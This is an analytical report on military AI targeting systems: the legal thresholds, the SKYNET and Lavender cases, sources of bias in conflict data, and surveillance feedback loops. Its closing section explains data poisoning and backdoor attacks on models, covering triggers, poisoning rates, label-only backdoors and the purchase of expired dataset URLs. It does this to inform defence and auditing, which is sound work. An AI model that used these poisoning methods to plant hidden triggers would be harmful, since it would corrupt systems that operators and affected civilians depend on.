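The law also limits this trade-off. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* quotes an edition of the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual that rejected this legal presumption. Under the manual's July 2023 revision, commanders are to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Neither the protocol nor the manual gives a percentage that could serve as the threshold.

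Engineers can measure how many errors each threshold produces, but they have no special authority to decide how bad those errors are. In its observations on its report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that technical indicators can't replace human judgement of whether a person is a lawful target, and that commanders remain responsible for that judgement. This suggests that the commander who answers for the strikes should set the threshold, with legal advice. It would also make sense to require that commander's approval for any later change, because an officer with a daily quota of targets has a reason to lower the threshold.

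### SKYNET

Analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to find al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million phones in Pakistan, as part of a program called SKYNET. They used metadata, which shows where a phone was and whom it contacted but not the content of the calls. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked their June 2012 presentation, which appears in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015).

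SKYNET's developers had only seven known courier phones to learn from, and they described each phone by 80 features. The Intercept published a second set of slides that lists the behaviour SKYNET looked for: repeated trips between particular cities, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, switching the phone off often, and receiving calls but not making them.

To test the method, the analysts hid one of the seven phones, trained on the other six, and checked whether the hidden phone stood out from 100,000 random Pakistani phones, which they assumed were innocent. Their first model averaged the couriers' features and looked for phones close to that average. With the threshold set to find half the couriers, it flagged 20% of the random phones. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reduced this to 0.18%. The analysts then added phone numbers from intelligence reports containing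 the word "courier", keeping only those with "interesting" travel patterns, and the rate fell to 0.008%. That filter may have built the analysts' own idea of a courier into the labels.

Even a false-positive rate as low as 0.008% gives 4,400 false alarms when applied to 55 million phones, and a rate of 0.18% gives 99,000. The number of real couriers isn't public. If they had 100 phones, the model with the lower rate would find 50 of them, and about 1% of its alarms would be correct. Half of its alarms would be correct only if the couriers had 8,800 phones.

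Even these error rates are rough, since 0.008% of a sample of 100,000 is only eight phones. Recall is much less certain, because finding four couriers out of seven is compatible with a true recall of about 18% to 90%.

The analysts also ran the model on all 55 million phones. According to the NSA slides, 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, while a random selection of 500 would have contained fewer than one. This is decent evidence that the model picked up a real pattern, but not that it found couriers, since the visible part of the list included members of the Taliban and of Pakistan's intelligence service.

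The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slide describes him as a member of al-Qaeda. He "absolutely" denied this to The Intercept (2015), and the NSA declined to answer questions about it. Zaidan already had a watch-list number, so SKYNET doesn't seem to be what first put him under suspicion. But his case shows how a model can detect a pattern of behaviour correctly and still misjudge the person, because a reporter who covers al-Qaeda may well travel and make calls like someone who works for it.

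Defenders of the program can reply that SKYNET only produced leads. The slides support this. The second set includes a step in which a person evaluates and prioritises the travel reports, and the courier slides call the results preliminary. Just Security thinks it unlikely that the US chose targets using SKYNET alone, and more likely that metadata was one of several sources. No public document connects a SKYNET score to a particular strike.

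If that's right, a precision of 1% might be acceptable, because most false alarms would take up some of an analyst's time and intrude somewhat on an innocent person's privacy. But the analysts' later checks could make a case look stronger without adding much independent evidence. They included looking at a suspect's travel, contacts and handset sharing, which come from much the same phone data as the original score.

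### Lavender

Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed for +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said the system rated how likely a person was to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to Mezha.Media, the rating ran from 1 to 100 and was based on surveillance data about almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Abraham told Democracy Now! that the system marked as many as 37,000 people.

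The officers put the error rate at about 10%, which the army reportedly considered tolerable, according to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI. This must be the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, because a false-positive rate of 10% would have put about 230,000 innocent people on a list of 37,000. On the officers' figures, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were errors, a false-positive rate of roughly 0.16%. SKYNET's earlier model had almost the same rate, 0.18%, but its alarms were nearly all false unless Pakistan had tens of thousands of couriers. The share of alarms that were false differs mostly because of the base rate, since members of armed groups were far more common in Gaza than al-Qaeda couriers were in Pakistan.

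*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reports that the 10% figure came from a manual check of several hundred people the system had marked. A sample of that size is large enough for a reasonable estimate of the list at that moment. But one officer told Abraham that the number of people marked kept changing, because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the army used a broader definition, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

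That could mean a lower score threshold, a looser definition, or both. Either way, an accuracy figure measured at one setting doesn't apply to another. Suppose a list of 20,000 people is 90% correct, and lowering the threshold adds 17,000 more, of whom 60% are correct. The longer list is 76% correct, with 8,800 errors instead of 2,000.

Human review could have caught some of these errors. According to Longreads (2024), one officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check might catch a militant's phone that his wife was now using, but it wouldn't catch a male civilian. The officer was describing only his own practice, so others may have taken more or less time.

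The Israeli military denies that Lavender uses AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and told reporters that it is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources (Fortune, 2024). In a June 2024 statement, the military confirmed that it uses Lavender but objected that the press reports relied on unidentified sources (IDF, 2024). The 37,000, the 10%, the changing threshold and the 20 seconds all come from anonymous sources. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, but that criticism of their methods doesn't include a measured error rate.

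The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because software that cross-references records and ranks people by how many suspicious records match them could be called a database or a predictive model. The more important disagreement is over whether officers investigated each person independently or mostly accepted the ranking. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cautions that it is hard to identify such a system's precise role in a particular use of force without privileged access. Nobody with that access has published Lavender's scores, its thresholds or the results of its checks.

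## Finding bias in the training data

The hand check that reportedly produced Lavender's 10% error rate could only work if the checkers knew who belonged to an armed group. Checkers often have only the records the model learned from, so if the model repeats a mistake in those records, they will count it as correct.

Data bias is a systematic difference between a system's data and the conditions in which the system is used. It leads to systematic errors that more data of the same kind won't fix. If labellers randomly mistake one truck in ten for a tank, the errors mostly cancel out over thousands of images, but if they label every fuel truck as a missile carrier, thousands more images labelled the same way only make the model more confident in the mistake.

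When governments raise bias in talks on military AI, they usually mean unfairness, a narrower sense of the word in which a system works worse for people of a particular sex, ethnicity or class. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), note that some experts use the word neutrally and would call a self-driving car trained in London biased towards London. A detector that misses people in wheelchairs is biased in both senses, but one that misses tanks in snow is biased only in the neutral sense.

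The academics Bode and Bhila, writing on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law and policy blog, sort bias into three categories by origin. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and attitudes and enters the system through the data. Technical bias comes from design choices and from how the model processes data. Emergent bias comes from how particular users interact with the finished system. SIPRI uses nearly the same categories, which it calls society, development and use. These categories help establish who is responsible for a bias, but following the steps by which people produce the data, in order, is a more practical way to find an error.

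### What was collected

Raven Sentry, the attack forecaster in Afghanistan, drew partly on news reports, and reporters don't hear about every attack. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) compared a military dataset of almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with international news coverage, and found that attacks in places with mobile phone coverage were more likely to be reported.

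This can create a relationship that doesn't exist. In the attacks that reached the news, phone coverage seemed to increase violence. Weidmann writes in a summary of the article that one would conclude from the military records that it had no effect. The article's abstract is more cautious and attributes the apparent effect "partly" to reporting. This mattered because an earlier study of Africa had found a large effect. Popular Science's *Can The Expansion Of Cell Phone Coverage Lead To Violent Conflict?* quotes what seems to be that study, which estimated that extending coverage to an area raised the probability of a conflict event there by between 50% and nearly 300%.

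Weidmann had no military records for Africa, so he used a test that doesn't need them. An attack that kills 20 people will probably make the news with or without a phone signal, while a minor one may go unreported where there is no signal. If phone coverage causes violence, the effect should be about as strong among severe attacks as among minor ones. If the effect comes from reporting, it should shrink as severity rises, and in the African data it did. The original study's authors have disputed this, and their own versions of the test did not suggest reporting bias.

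A forecasting model's test data may contain the same error as its training data, in which case testing won't reveal it. Suppose two valleys each have 100 attacks a year, and the news covers 80 in the valley with a phone signal and 30 in the other. A model that forecasts 80 and 30 will get a perfect score against the news record, and a commander who trusts it will send too few troops to the second valley.

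Reporting depends on more than phones. *News Media Reporting Patterns and our Biased Understanding of Global Unrest* (Shaver, 2022) compared news-based datasets with official records from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines, South Africa and Syria. Whether the news-based data included an event depended on the intensity of the violence, the weapon, the target and the perpetrator, and the data under-reported attacks that killed nobody. Shaver also repeated published studies with media-based data and could not reproduce their results.

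ACLED, a widely used dataset of political violence, has similar problems. Its notes on Afghanistan describe limited access to remote and insurgent-held areas, and journalists who avoid sensitive subjects because of intimidation and attacks. *Conflict, mobility and fragmentation in the African interurban network* (2026) found that ACLED's event counts rise with a country's population, with a correlation of 0.59. More people could produce more violence, more reporting, or both. GDELT, a database that codes events automatically from the news, misses local-language reports of conflicts in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia because it is heavily skewed towards English, according to *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026).

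A country's politics can also bias its news coverage. Baum and Zhukov, in *Filtering Revolution*, studied coverage of the 2011 Libyan uprising in newspapers from 113 countries. Papers in non-democracies under-reported protests and largely ignored government atrocities while over-reporting those by rebels, and papers in democracies did the opposite. A model trained on one set of papers would give a different account of who was attacking whom than a model trained on the other.

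The best check is a second record made in a different way, such as Weidmann's military dataset. But official records also have gaps. Soldiers probably record attacks on soldiers more completely than attacks on villagers, and governments may conceal harm they have caused. *Strategic Reporting* models a government's choice to disclose or conceal such harm mathematically, with the US drone programme as one example. In one stable outcome of the model, the government never discloses its illegitimate violence.

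### Who labelled it, and by what definition

Labels can be biased even when people apply their definitions consistently. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), whose death counts the ViEWS forecasts use as labels, separates deaths in battle from the deliberate killing of civilians. *The uncounted dead* (2025) argues that UCDP's coding rules favour government accounts. When a government's shells or air strikes kill civilians, UCDP consistently codes the deaths as "battle-related" or incidental. A model trained on those labels to predict deliberate attacks on civilians would learn that armed groups carry them out on the ground and that air forces seldom do. The paper's evidence is from Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, so its findings may not hold everywhere.

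Dataset makers disagree about definitions. In 2023, Clionadh Raleigh and Roudabeh Kishi, who have worked on ACLED, and a colleague argued that other datasets' definitions, sources and coding choices obscure patterns of instability. UCDP's director replied with a paper titled *Measurement Sophistry*. In *An agenda for addressing bias in conflict data* (2022), Miller, Kishi and colleagues, writing as curators of such data, accept that all data have biases.

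The reported changes in whom Lavender counted as a Hamas operative are a military example of this problem. One way to detect it is to relabel a sample of the training data under a different reasonable definition, retrain the model and count how many names move on or off the list. If thousands do, the definition strongly affects who is named.

Another check is to have two people label the same cases separately, though their raw agreement can be misleading when what they are looking for is rare. If each labeller marks 5% of people as fighters completely at random, they will agree about 90% of the time, because both usually choose "not a fighter". Statisticians therefore use Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two labellers each mark 5% of people as fighters and agree on 95% of cases, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905),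 or about 0.47, which is mediocre. Labels can be wrong even when kappa is 1, since two analysts who had the same training may share a wrong assumption.

### Proxies for hostility

No sensor can measure hostility, so developers use a proxy, which is something measurable that they expect to go with it. SKYNET used phone habits, such as swapping SIM cards, as proxies. Bruun and Bo, also writing on the Red Cross committee's blog, describe a hypothetical system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy in a place where migrant workers often use them.

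Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of fighters use prepaid phones, compared with 10% of civilians in general but 50% of migrant workers. For most people, using a prepaid phone multiplies the odds of being a fighter by 6. For migrant workers, it multiplies them by only 1.2. A model that hasn't learned this difference will apply the factor of 6 to everyone, overstating the odds fivefold for migrant workers who use prepaid phones. Analysts can check for this bias by measuring how common the proxy is among known civilians in each group.

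SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes other cases in which a proxy fails. If a system learned to treat groups of young men with guns as hostile, it could flag hunters, or wedding guests who fire into the air. If it used phone activity to estimate how many civilians are near a target, it could treat a village with few phones as almost empty. These cases are also hypothetical, and some come from an expert workshop.

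Blanchard and Bruun point out that even after developers remove characteristics such as ethnicity from the data, a model can still find patterns they don't notice. A person's district, language and phone contacts may together reveal their ethnicity almost perfectly. Developers can test for this by training a second model to predict ethnicity from the remaining data. If the second model succeeds, the original could be using the same information.

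### Groups and places the data leave out

A model usually does worst on whatever was rare in its training data, which Bode and Bhila call class-imbalance bias. SIPRI gives the example of a detector that has never been trained on people in wheelchairs and fails to detect them near a target. It also cites figures suggesting that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict, so data from before the war would understate their share.

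A model trained on data from one place can also be less accurate in another. Blanchard and Bruun mention a threat-detection tool that learned from rural data and may be inaccurate in a city, and a system that learned from Western churches what protected buildings look like. In a real case, Maven's models became less accurate when they were moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines. According to Bode and Bhila, Maven was first meant to help label data for the campaign against Islamic State, so its developers had particular people in mind.

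An overall accuracy figure can hide this bias. If a detector finds 40% of people in wheelchairs and 91% of everyone else, and people in wheelchairs make up 2% of the people in the test images, its overall recall is still 90%. A subgroup audit would reveal the gap by calculating error rates separately for each group.

But the audit needs enough people in each group. A test set of 1,000 people would contain 20 in wheelchairs, and if the model finds 8 of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. If auditors also separate women from men, or day from night, they soon have only a handful of people in each group. They also have to choose the groups in advance, and few would think to include wedding guests.

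### Synthetic data

When real examples are scarce, developers can make artificial ones, for instance by rendering a three-dimensional model of a missile launcher in thousands of positions. Bode and Bhila mention such synthetic data as a remedy for class imbalance. It can help a good deal when developers know the object well, because its shape doesn't depend on opinion.

Synthetic data works less well for human behaviour. Participants at SIPRI's workshop discussed a hypothetical weapon that holds fire when it detects a person with both arms raised. They objected that people surrender in different ways in different cultures, and real images of surrender are scarce. A developer could fill the gap with 10,000 artificial images, but they would show whatever the developer thinks surrender looks like. The model could then score extremely well on a test of synthetic images but fail to recognise a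 man kneeling with his hands behind his head. For nuclear attack, there are no modern real examples to correct the designer's assumptions.

To expose these errors, testers should measure accuracy only on real images. They can also change an assumption, such as how much camouflage the launcher carries, then generate the data again and see whether the results change. Without real test cases, this second check shows how much the assumption matters but not whether it is right.

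### Retraining on the system's own results

Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of hostile activity, and a commander has 1,000 hours of drone surveillance a month. Out of habit, the commander gives 600 hours to A and 400 to B. If an hour over either district turns up 0.1 incidents on average, the records will show 60 incidents in A and 40 in B.

A model retrained on these records estimates that 60% of the activity is in A. The commander therefore sends 600 hours to A again, and the new records again show 60 incidents there and 40 in B. The forecast appears accurate every month, even though the activity is split evenly between A and B.

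Here the gap stays the same because the commander divides the hours in exact proportion to the recorded incidents. It widens if the commander gives the district with more recorded incidents more than its proportional share, or if one district really is slightly more active. The next table shows A's share of the hours in each case.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 13 | Correct share |
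|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal activity, hours follow last month's incidents | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Equal activity, ten more points each month to the district with more incidents | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| A is 10% more active, hours follow last month's incidents | 60% | 62% | 64% | 67% | 82% | 52% |

In the last row, each hour over A yields 10% more incidents than an hour over B. The ratio of A's incidents to B's is therefore 1.1 times the ratio of their hours. The next month's hours are split in that new ratio, so the small real difference compounds each month.

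*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for police patrols. The model is an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each district. Drawing a ball sends an officer to that district, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. When the crime rates are equal, the share of red balls settles at a random value, so the officers never learn that the districts are the same. That value follows a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting counts. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, the red share will usually settle between 50% and 69%. With 6 and 4, it could easily settle anywhere from 30% to 86%.

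The result is worse when the districts' crime rates differ. If one district has a rate of 10% and the other 11%, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second. In a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, Ensign and colleagues started with 609 past incidents in one area and 379 in another. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the model eventually sent all of them there.

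Including incidents that are recorded regardless of where patrols go will reduce the error. In policing these are calls from residents, and a military equivalent would be a rocket that hits a base. Ensign and colleagues gave such reports the same weight as crimes officers found, and their formula implies that the first area's share would then settle at about 60%, much closer to 56.7%. They assumed residents report crime at its true rate, and they suspect this assumption makes the result look better than it would be in practice.

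The algorithm in these studies, PredPol, used mathematics developed to model earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays the explanation that this works for earthquakes but not for policing because seismographs are everywhere and will register an earthquake wherever it happens. Drones can miss events because they don't cover every area.

Feedback doesn't always increase bias. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used real crime data from Baltimore and found that bias grew in most scenarios, but not constantly, because changing crime patterns sometimes moved the police elsewhere. All this evidence comes from mathematics and simulation, and no public study has measured a feedback loop of this kind in a military system.

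The conditions for one seem common, though. Blanchard and Bruun describe a dataset that correctly records where forces have targeted terrorist cells, but over-represents the places those forces watched most. Bode and Bhila worry about a system that keeps picking out people of a certain appearance from one neighbourhood and, if nobody corrects it, comes to treat everyone like them as a threat. They add that armed forces may use such systems to add targets by linking more and more people to those already on the list.

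The check is easy if someone logged the surveillance hours. Dividing incidents by hours gives 60/600 in A and 40/400 in B, or 0.1 incidents per hour in both. Developers can also simulate the feedback loop before deployment, as *FairSense* (2025) does to estimate how unfairness builds up over time.

### What bias means for the laws of war

SIPRI's 2025 report links two kinds of error to different legal duties. It is a careful legal analysis based on five interviews and a workshop of 15 experts, and it doesn't measure how often bias causes harm.

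In the first kind of error, the system misidentifies a civilian or a civilian building as a target. This threatens the principle of distinction, which requires forces to direct attacks only at military objectives. In the second, the system fails to detect civilians who are present, so the commander's estimate of civilian harm leaves them out. This threatens the principle of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

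Neither error automatically makes an attack illegal. Much depends on whether the attacker could reasonably have foreseen the bias and whether it met its duty to take all feasible precautions, including checking that the target is military. An attacker may breach that duty through negligence, without intent. SIPRI suggests that relying only on data from Western media could count as negligent. On this reading, an armed force that skips a subgroup audit takes a legal risk as well as a technical one.

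The experts disagreed about target profiles, the lists of characteristics that mark someone as a target. Some thought that very general profiles are hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each person individually. Others thought the law gives armed forces broad discretion. SIPRI argues that this discretion does not cover unreasonable criteria that produce foreseeable, systematic errors. Using a prepaid phone card would probably be such a criterion once someone had measured how many civilians use one.

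Sources differ on whether bias violates the ban on "adverse distinction", meaning discrimination based on race, sex, religion or similar grounds. Bode and Bhila say that the law clearly prohibits adverse distinction and that the practices this term covers tend to define algorithmic bias. SIPRI is more cautious because, although the ban certainly protects prisoners and others in a force's hands, states haven't settled whether it applies to choosing targets. SIPRI's caution seems justified, but it may make little difference in practice, because forces must take constant care to spare civilians in any case.

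### Whether people are any less biased

Human analysts are biased too, and an army that rejects a biased model may go back to people with the same assumptions. Those people may well have labelled the model's training data. Blanchard and Bruun cite research on drone warfare in which forces assumed, without machine learning, that men of a certain age in a certain place were lawful targets.

No published study seems to have compared the bias of military analysts and models on the same cases. The 2024 tests of Maven against human analysts compared overall performance, and nobody has reported the results by group. Bruun and Bo argue that AI makes an old problem worse because it works faster, on a larger scale and less transparently, leaving users less time to notice a mistake. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, goes further, saying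 that AI amplifies human bias. Acheson directs a disarmament campaign and opposes military AI altogether. Both claims are plausible, but neither Acheson nor Bruun and Bo offer measurements to support them.

Replacing many analysts with one model changes how errors combine. Suppose 10,000 innocent migrant workers all use prepaid phones, and 100 analysts review 100 of them each. If 10 of the analysts believe that a prepaid phone means an enemy, they will wrongly flag 1,000 people. If one model has learned that rule and reviews everybody, it will flag all 10,000. A second opinion also loses its value, because running the same model again repeats a mistake that a second analyst might catch.

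The contrast is smaller when analysts share a doctrine and make the same mistakes. An error in a single model is also easier to find and correct. Auditors can run the model on 10,000 test cases overnight, which would be impractical with an analyst, and one correction applies everywhere the model is used. So a model could be less biased than the people it replaces, if someone tests it and has reliable answers to test it against.

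It is harder to compare analysts' bias with a model's once the model is in use. Bode and Bhila cite research suggesting that people may inherit a system's bias and keep it after they stop using the system. An armed force that wants to make the comparison should therefore test its analysts before it introduces the model.

### Remedies, and what to do without a true answer

Reweighting corrects for unequal collection. Ensign and colleagues do this by discarding incidents at random, with a probability equal to the district's share of the patrols. In the drone example, this discards 60% of A's 60 incidents and 40% of B's 40, which leaves 24 in each. When they filtered PredPol's data this way, its forecasts were still noisy, but they moved around the correct ratio instead of drifting away from it.

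Reweighting works only if an hour of surveillance reveals the same share of incidents in both districts. If B is forested and drones there see half as much, B will still look quieter than it is. Reweighting also can't help a district with no surveillance, because there are no recorded incidents to weight. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if the records don't track the true crime rates.

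Collecting new data is the more direct remedy. A commander could divide 10% of surveillance hours equally among districts, whatever the model recommends, and check the model using only the data from those hours. This would eventually expose a large error, but small differences would take much longer to find. If each district received 50 of these hours a month, it would take about 14 years to distinguish a rate of 0.10 incidents per hour from 0.11. Those hours would also be unavailable for places where the commander expects trouble.

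Collecting more data about people to correct bias could also reduce the privacy of the groups it is supposed to protect. SIPRI notes that a dataset which represents a local population well requires more surveillance of that population, including minorities who may already have reason to fear it.

Documentation makes the other remedies possible. SIPRI's experts wanted operators to know what the training data represented, how people labelled it, how developers trained the system and how it performed in tests. The documentation should also include surveillance hours and the date of each target record. Even complete documentation describes only the data that somebody collected. Suppliers may also refuse to share such details. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it isn't clear how many governments would hold to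 that.

Bias is hardest to find when nobody observes the true answer. A patrol can walk up to a vehicle and see whether it is a tank, but if a strike kills a man whom a model marked as a militant, there may be no investigation. The records may still list him as a militant and become training data for the next model. A subgroup audit is little use here, because it compares the model's output with the labels. If the labels wrongly mark twice as many people as militants in one ethnic group as in another, a model that copies them perfectly will still score 100% for both groups.

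Analysts can sometimes estimate how many attacks are missing from their data by comparing two incomplete records. Suppose a military log lists 60 attacks and a human rights group lists 50, with 30 on both lists. The military recorded 30 of the group's 50, or 60%, so its 60 attacks are probably about 60% of the total. That puts the total at about 100, of which about 20 are on neither list. The estimate assumes that the lists are independent. If both omit attacks in valleys without a phone signal, the real total is higher, and analysts couldn't tell this from the lists alone.

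Without a second record to check the data against, auditors can still test how much the results depend on a definition, a proxy or a simulated assumption. They might find, for example, that a list of suspects would lose a third of its names under another reasonable definition of "militant". But they can't tell which version of the list is closer to the truth, so any accuracy figure for the model measures how well it agrees with the people who labelled the data.

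## Attacks on the data, the model and its suppliers

A labeller who mistakes fuel trucks for missile carriers produces the same training data as one whom an enemy has paid to mislabel them. But an enemy can choose the error, and will probably choose one that nobody is checking for. An enemy could also tamper with the finished model, or change only the records around it.

### The attacker's goals, access and knowledge

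*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks on predictive AI by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. Some attackers want to make the system unusable, for instance by causing so many false alarms that operators switch it off. Special operators in Somalia disconnected Maven because of its errors, though nobody had attacked it. Other attackers want the system to make a particular mistake, such as labelling a missile launcher a truck. Attackers may also want information about the training data or the model, which could reveal what an army can recognise.

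The attacker's access limits which of these are possible.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Training examples or their labels | Teach the model something false |
| The model's internal numbers | Plant a behaviour directly in the model |
| The training code, including borrowed software libraries | Corrupt the models that developers train with it |
| What the sensors see | Fool an honest model, or set off a planted behaviour |
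| Queries to the finished model | Work out how the model behaves, or copy it |

In a "white-box" attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A "black-box" attacker knows almost nothing about it, but may be able to send inputs and see the outputs. Researchers often assume a white-box attacker to test a defence against the worst case. Real attackers of military systems would usually know much less, but secrecy gives only partial protection because a supplier may build on a public model and some poisoning methods work on several designs.

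### Data poisoning

Anyone who can change the labels in the training data can change what the model learns. The crudest form of data poisoning is to mislabel a large number of examples. This makes the whole model less accurate, so its owner will probably notice the damage in any ordinary test.

Targeted poisoning is harder to notice. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, of which 50 show one type of mobile launcher, and an attacker has relabelled that type as "truck" throughout the training data. Even if the model gets all 50 wrong, its overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. Testers who calculated accuracy separately for each vehicle type would find the problem, unless the attacker had also relabelled the test images, because the model would then be marked correct for calling these launchers trucks.

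Some attackers can influence the training examples but not the labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe software that detects cyber attacks on industrial equipment. Engineers often retrain it on recent readings because the equipment changes with age, and an attacker who feeds in false readings beforehand can train it to treat an attack as normal. An army that retrains on fresh images of enemy vehicles, as the Americans did overnight in Ukraine, takes a similar risk. The enemy decides what to park in view of the satellite, and if a labeller mistakes a decoy for a tank, the model will learn to make the same mistake.

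### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. To plant one, attackers add the trigger, such as a small coloured square, to some of the training images and give those images the label they want. The model learns to associate the square with that label because the two always appear together, and it learns everything else normally from the remaining images. Later, the attackers put the square on a real object so that the model gives the object that label.

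Ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor because test images hardly ever contain the trigger. If the backdoor works 90% of the time and one test image in 10,000 contains the trigger, measured accuracy will fall by less than 0.01 percentage points. Researchers therefore use two tests. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, a 2026 paper on image classifiers, tests models once on clean images and once on images stamped with the trigger. A defender can run only the clean test, because the defender doesn't know the trigger.

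Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated the first attack of this kind. They first attacked a network that reads handwritten digits, using a few bright pixels in the corner of the image as the trigger. The attack worked even when only 10% of the training images were poisoned. They then trained a traffic-sign detector on a dataset of 8,612 images, to which they had added stop signs with a yellow square and the label "speed limit". The detector misread about 90% of stop signs with the square, but its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, almost the same as the 90.0% of a detector trained without the poisoned images. When they stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

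Most outsiders would find it difficult to poison 10% of a dataset, but the attack in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) needed far less. The attacker is an outside labeller who can change labels but can't edit images, so the trigger has to be a feature that some images already contain, such as a background colour. This normally exposes the attack, because the model also misclassifies clean test images that contain the feature. Earlier label-only attacks often reduced the model's accuracy by more than 8 percentage points to succeed half the time.

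Xu and colleagues used a generative model to search for a natural variation that was easy for a classifier to learn but had little to do with the classes. They relabelled the images that showed it most strongly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they changed the labels of 0.5% of the training images outside the target class (about 225 of 45,000). The backdoor worked on 97.9% of triggered test images, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On a test of 1,000 images, a one-point drop is ten images, which could easily be chance.

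This is good evidence that accuracy tests can miss a backdoor, but weaker evidence that an enemy could use one in battle. Xu and colleagues added the trigger to the test images using software that they had given the true class of each image. An enemy would have to reproduce the trigger on a real vehicle, seen from above and in changing light. The attack was also less effective on photographs that could contain several kinds of object, where it succeeded about 70% of the time. The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes experiments in which backdoors worked on models that classify land use and road quality from overhead images.

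Maven's vision models are detectors, which have to locate objects as well as classify them, and the evidence on how easily poisoned data can compromise detectors conflicts. *CIS-BA* (2025) tested a common detector, YOLOv3, using a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger. The attack's success rate levelled off once more than 0.9% of the training images were poisoned, and ordinary detection stayed stable. *BadDet+* (2026) reports much less success with several other methods on traffic signs. In its tests, poisoned data alone did not make detectors overlook objects, and it made them misclassify objects only in certain designs and at poisoning rates above 50%.

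The triggers and detectors differed between the two papers, which may explain the gap. *BadDet+* suggests that an enemy who controls only some of the data might well fail against a military detector. A corrupt supplier, or any other enemy who controls the training process, has a much better chance.

### Whether it has happened

No government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a fielded military model was poisoned. The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues document are all civilian. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, spammers tried to corrupt Gmail's spam filter by sending millions of emails. Attackers have also submitted altered samples of ransomware to a virus-sharing platform, causing the VirusTotal service to misclassify that ransomware. All these systems kept learning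 from material anyone could send them.

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. Alice Saltini, in a commentary for the European Leadership Network, thinks adversaries are probably already trying to exploit weaknesses in military AI, but she doesn't name a case. Both could be right. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because armed forces would have reasons to keep an attack secret and a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses its trigger.

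### Labellers, datasets and borrowed models

Xu and colleagues tested a backdoor attack in which the attacker had access to only 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data, and the backdoor worked 90.3% of the time. If ten people each labelled an equal share of a dataset, one corrupt labeller might therefore be enough to plant a backdoor.

Having two people label every image would expose the changed labels, but only if someone resolved every disagreement. If two honest labellers would disagree on 5% of 50,000 images, the attacker's 225 changed labels would be mixed in with about 2,500 honest disagreements. Random spot checks would find fewer of the changed labels, since a check of 500 images would include only two or three of them.

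Public datasets carry a different risk because some list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images. When an address expires, anyone can buy it and replace the picture. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written with other American agencies and their British, Australian and New Zealand counterparts, puts the cost of buying enough addresses to poison a dataset effectively at roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. Datasets made from pages that anyone can edit are also vulnerable. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia.

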